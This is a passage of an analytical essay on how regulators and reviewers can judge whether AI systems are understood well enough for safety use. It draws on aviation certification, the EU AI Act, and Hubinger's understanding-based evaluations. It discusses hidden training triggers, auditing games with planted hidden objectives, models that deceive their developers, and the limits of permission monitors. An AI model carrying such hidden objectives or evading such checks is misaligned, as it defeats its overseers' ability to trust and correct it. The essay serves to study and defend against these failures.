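Anderson applies the conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware normally confined each program to its own area of memory. But when a program needed to read or write outside data, the operating system did this for it, mostly with that restriction switched off. Even if the operating system counted as the monitor, it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which the panel considered too many to analyse and test completely.

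At the pace of the earlier worked example, 50 lines every quarter of an hour, one person could read that many instructions in seven or eight months. Ruling out unwanted interactions is harder. If any of 5,000 fifty-line pieces can affect any other, there are about 12.5 million pairs to consider.

The panel also explained why attempted break-ins were no substitute. Organisations hired "tiger teams" to attack their computers, and every known team had succeeded. Even if a team failed, the panel wrote, the only conclusion would be that the system's security was unknown. The statistical rule that a thousand trials without a failure put the failure rate below 0.3% doesn't apply, because it assumes that cases come up at random, and an attacker chooses them.

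For a computer to be certified, the panel wanted its builders to start with a simple model of who may do what and prove that the model is secure. They would then turn the model into a design in stages, showing at each stage that the more detailed version is faithful to the one before. A reader works through a comprehensible artifact in Flint's sense in a similar way, checking each level against the story above it. The panel saw little chance of making a finished system secure by adding protections. The US Department of Defense later included the condition about size in the upper classes of its criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book.

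A large neural network cannot meet that condition, but the software around it can. The program that controls which files an AI agent may open might have a few hundred lines, and a reviewer could understand it completely while knowing nothing about the network. This is useful but limited. If the agent is allowed to read the payroll and send email, a monitor that checks each permission separately won't stop it from emailing the payroll to a stranger.

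The panel also acknowledged that a builder might hide a "trap door" in the underlying software that suspends the controls when someone activates it. It proposed having vetted people write the security code in a protected environment. That isn't enough for a trained network, because training might produce a hidden trigger that no one intended, such as Hubinger's example of the factors of RSA-2048.

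### Aircraft systems that are hard to comprehend

Aviation regulators accept that some systems will be too complicated to understand directly, and ask what else the manufacturer must provide. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is non-binding guidance, defines a system as "complex" if its workings, possible failures or the consequences of those failures are "difficult to comprehend without the aid of analytical methods".

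The definition leaves out who has to find the system difficult, so it has the same gap as Flint's notion of a simple story. It is still useful because the FAA treats complex systems differently. Methods that work for simple, conventional systems may miss hazards in complex ones, so for these the FAA also looks to *development assurance*, which is planned, systematic work to gain adequate confidence that people have found and corrected the errors in a system's requirements, design and implementation.

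The FAA wants catastrophic failures to be so improbable that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a given type. Testing alone could not show that an aircraft meets this standard. Suppose 2,000 aircraft will each fly 60,000 hours, or 120 million hours in total. To be 95% confident that the expected number of catastrophes is below one, the manufacturer would need 360 million hours of testing without a catastrophe, three times as long as the fleet will ever fly. The manufacturer therefore has to argue from how the aircraft works, for example by showing that a catastrophe would require several independent failures.

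The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it allows no single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely. By that standard, three single-stage sorting networks that vote on the answer would count as one, because they share a weakness. A manufacturer can hardly satisfy the rule without knowing what causes the failures, even though the rule doesn't mention understanding.

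Large neural networks clearly count as complex under the FAA's definition. But that definition assumes analytical methods can make a complex system comprehensible, and such methods barely exist for these networks. ARC applied its best methods to a network with 432 parameters and could not fully explain it. The FAA's definitions include no separate category for a system that people still can't comprehend after analysis.

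Development assurance also depends on written requirements. An engineer can trace a requirement for ordinary software to a part of the design and then to particular lines of code, but nobody can do this for a network that learned its task from examples. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) therefore concludes that existing standards, including the main one for aircraft software, are insufficient for systems developed from data instead of requirements.

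### The European aviation regulator and AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is trying to fill this gap. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". EASA's description, like the formula of Zhu and colleagues, makes the adequacy of an explanation depend on its recipient and purpose, and it doesn't require anyone to know the mechanism.

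A concept paper that EASA issued in March 2024 is more specific, and some of its objectives would be hard for a large model to meet. Under one objective, developers who build a ready-made model into their own system should analyse and deactivate the functions they don't use. That is feasible for a device with a list of functions, but nobody has such a list for a language model, and its abilities don't have separate switches.

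The paper also expects developers to describe the conditions in which a model will operate, and to evaluate it on every pair of their settings. Five conditions, such as weather and time of day, with four settings each, make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests include every pair of settings. These tests include only a quarter of the three-way combinations, so they could easily miss a failure that occurs only when fog, darkness and a wet runway coincide.

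A more basic weakness of behavioural testing is that somebody has to think of the conditions to test. A developer of a sorting network might choose the length of the list and the range of the numbers, test every pair of settings, and never vary the spacing between the numbers. A tester who had read Gatmiry and colleagues' work on the mechanism would know to vary the spacing too. Even partial understanding of a mechanism can therefore make a behavioural test much better.

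Some of EASA's explainability objectives apply again if a company wants to move an approved model to another airport or use it for a different task. A company that buys a model also has to meet these objectives, and if the seller's documents are inadequate, it has to find another way to meet them.

For AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work, EASA suggests an exemption that resembles the checker for the sorting network. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on unverified output in a safety-related activity, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

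None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, those comments were still unanswered in September, and a second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. In June EASA (2026) also released a draft that extends its guidance to operations where the human user may be absent. When no one is there to receive an explanation as the system acts, people have to understand the system beforehand or work out afterwards what happened.

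### What the EU requires overseers to understand

EASA wrote its proposal in response to the part of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. In that part, Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. Article 14 requires them to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must also be able to notice unexpected behaviour, resist the tendency to rely too much on the output, and stop the system.

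Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in products that already have their own EU rules. Aircraft, cars and trains will get their AI requirements mainly through those existing rules. High-risk systems in service before the new dates are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

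Knowing a system's capacities and limitations is less demanding than knowing how it works. An overseer of a single-stage sorting network could satisfy Article 14 by knowing that it sorts random lists well and fails when the numbers are close together. But she can know only the limitations that somebody has discovered, and the developers who saw only perfect test scores had none to report.

The EU postponed the duties partly to allow time for technical standards, so reviewers do not yet have an agreed measure of how much understanding is enough.

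### Examining the developer's understanding

Regulators ask developers for information about a system. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger proposes also testing how well the developers understand "what sort of model they got and why they got it".

Hubinger was responding to documents such as OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a report the developer published about the model. It described behavioural tests, including one of whether the model could replicate itself without human help. Hubinger thought such tests were a good way to measure abilities, but feared they would become the accepted test of safety. If passing them meant a model was safe by definition, companies would have little reason to do the harder work of making sure it wasn't deceiving them. Anderson has a similar complaint about an earlier military report on computer security. Its criteria were necessary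 but not sufficient, and the panel thought publishing them may have done harm.

Hubinger would keep the behavioural tests and use them to set the standard of understanding, so that developers of more capable models would have to show that they understand more about them. He adds that the public would find this reasonable, since other industries don't normally deploy powerful systems without understanding them.

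It is hard for developers to show that they understand a model. Hubinger wanted a test that was not tied to one method, partly because methods change quickly. Studying the model's internals and arguing from how the training process works should both count. The test should also demand enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. He was not sure that anyone had ever understood a model that well, so there was no good example to copy.

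He considered several candidates, and was satisfied with none of them.

**Causal scrubbing** tests an explanation by replacing whatever activity the explanation treats as irrelevant, but an empty explanation can pass. In the earlier example of a network that adds a, b and c, suppose a researcher claims that every part of the network depends on all three numbers. She may then replace a part's activity only with activity from a run on the same three numbers, which changes nothing. The network keeps its full accuracy, and she scores 100% without having explained anything. When Hubinger wrote, Redwood Research was experimenting with a remedy that penalised larger explanations and let an opponent add back parts of the model that the researcher had called unimportant, to see whether they made a sizeable difference.

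The remedy deals with the empty explanation, but causal scrubbing still prescribes the form an explanation must take, and it measures an average over some set of inputs. Hubinger wants evaluations to address the worst case, because an explanation that holds on average over familiar inputs can miss a rare disaster, as behavioural tests can.

In an *auditing game*, one team deliberately gives a model a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it with their tools. Hubinger objected that the game tests the tools but doesn't establish how well anyone understands the particular model a company wants to release. He thought it could still be one part of an evaluation.

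Anthropic ran such a game in 2025, with a model similar to the one that recommended chocolate in soup. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three found it, and the fourth was the only team that couldn't examine the model's internals or training data. One game with four teams is little evidence about the tools in general, but it suggests that reviewers should care a good deal about what they are given access to.

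Some invented figures show how a reviewer could use the results of many games. Suppose her tools find nine in ten planted objectives and never raise a false alarm. Before the audit, she puts the chance of a hidden objective in a new model at 20%. If the tools find nothing, the chance falls to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. But an objective that arises by accident in training may be harder to find than one that researchers planted. If the tools find only half of those, the chance is still 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because there is no collection of accidental objectives to test the tools on.

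Predicting how a model will behave in new situations seems a more direct test, since whether it will act against its users is itself a question about new situations. Hubinger sees no reason to think that success on the predictions people can check would carry over to the ones that matter. Someone could do well by getting very good at guessing what comes next in web text, or by training a similar model and watching what it does, which would leave them in the same position as the analyst who runs a copy of the network.

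Hubinger tentatively suggested two more ideas in the comments on his essay. The first is to test whether developers can get rid of a failure purely by removing training data. This works only if they know which data taught the model to misbehave, whereas adding examples of good behaviour can cover up a fault whose cause nobody knows. He thought success would be real evidence of understanding, but he wasn't sure it would be either necessary or sufficient.

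Researchers could test their understanding of a small network by predicting how removing some of its training data would change it. Urdshals and Urdshals found by experiment that removing widely spaced lists from the training data changed how their sorting network's two attention heads worked together. Predicting that change would have shown that they understood how the data shaped the network. A commenter pointed out that when a model is near the limit of what any institution can afford to train even once, nobody can retrain it without the suspect data. Hubinger agreed that the literal test would be too expensive and hoped for an approximation. Another commenter suggested looking at methods that erase a concept from a trained model.

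The second idea, which came out of a conversation with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, is to require developers to explain, after each failure, exactly why it occurred. A company that could do this for every failure so far would have met a high standard, perhaps high enough to prevent future catastrophes. This approach depends on AI developing slowly enough for people to learn from failures, and it offers no protection if the first serious failure is irreversible.

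Explanations given after a failure can also be plausible but untested. A reviewer could ask the developer to use each explanation to predict a failure nobody has yet seen. If a developer says that a sorting network failed on the numbers from 40 to 55 because they were close together, the reviewer can try the numbers from 70 to 85. If the network fails on those too, the failure can't be explained by trouble with the number 47.

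### An imagined review

None of Hubinger's candidates would settle whether a model is understood, but a reviewer could use several of them to judge one system for one purpose. Suppose an airline's mechanics write 20,000 maintenance reports a month, of which about 200 are urgent. The airline wants a language model to pick out around 1,000 reports for an engineer to read immediately and to file the rest unread. The developer submits a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In it, the developer claims that "the model's behaviour is well understood".

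A reviewer can't assess a developer's claim to understand a system until she has divided the claim into parts. For each part, she asks what the developer has explained and to whom, at which layer of the system, with what error, and who has checked the explanation.

| Layer | What the developer explains | To whom | Error | Who can check it | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | Which files the model can read or change | Reviewer | None found in a complete reading of 400 lines | Any competent programmer | Yes |
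| Model's output | How often it files an urgent report | Reviewer and airline | Below 0.1%, if new reports resemble old ones | Anyone with test reports the developer hasn't seen | Yes, on that condition |
| Model's output | Which kinds of report it misjudges | Engineer on duty | Her score at predicting its mistakes | Reviewer, using new reports | Partly |
| Model's internals | Why it marked one report as urgent | Reviewer | The share of the computation left unexplained | Researchers with access to the internals | For some reports |
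| Model's internals | Why it will never file a report of a fire | Reviewer | Unknown | Nobody | No |

The 0.1% figure comes from a test on 3,000 past urgent reports, none of which the model filed. With about 200 urgent reports a month, the airline could still lose up to two or three a year. The figure stops being reliable if the airline buys a new type of aircraft or the mechanics adopt a new shorthand, and the reviewer can't be sure in advance which changes matter.

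A reviewer can test what engineers have learned from the developer's explanation by giving them 40 new reports, half of them of the kinds the developer says the model handles badly, and asking which ones the model will get wrong. A second group does the same without the explanation. If both groups score equally well, the explanation hasn't helped the first group predict the model's errors, even if they say it is clear.

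The easiest evidence to get about a model's reasons is the text it writes before it answers. Given a report of a burning smell in the cabin, it might write that the report is not urgent because the mechanic traced the smell to an oven. The reviewer should treat this explanation as a hypothesis, since people who read such texts were hardly better than chance at identifying which steps the model had relied on. She can test it by changing the report to say that nobody found the source. If the model still marks the report as not urgent, the oven was not the deciding reason. If it now marks the report as urgent, the explanation has passed one test, and she can try others, such as a smell that the mechanic traced to the wiring.

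An attribution graph would let her look inside the model, and it suits this task fairly well because the answer can be a single word. Graphs for a month's 200 urgent reports would take 200 to 400 hours, at one or two hours each. If the success rate that Lindsey and colleagues reported holds here, about 50 of the graphs would be satisfying. She would also want someone other than the developer to make some of them. EASA suggests that authorities ask early on what they can review directly and what needs independent assessment. A reviewer who can only send the model prompts would have to leave all examination of its internals to others.

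This work cannot fill in the last row of the table, and the airline's plan depends on that row because engineers never see the reports that the model files. The reviewer could refuse the plan and offer to approve one in which the model ranks the reports by urgency and engineers read all of them within a day. At two minutes each, about 670 reports a day would take around 22 hours to read, which is enough work for three engineers. A mistake by the model could then delay an urgent report by up to a day, and the airline's engineers can judge whether that delay is acceptable without knowing how the model works.
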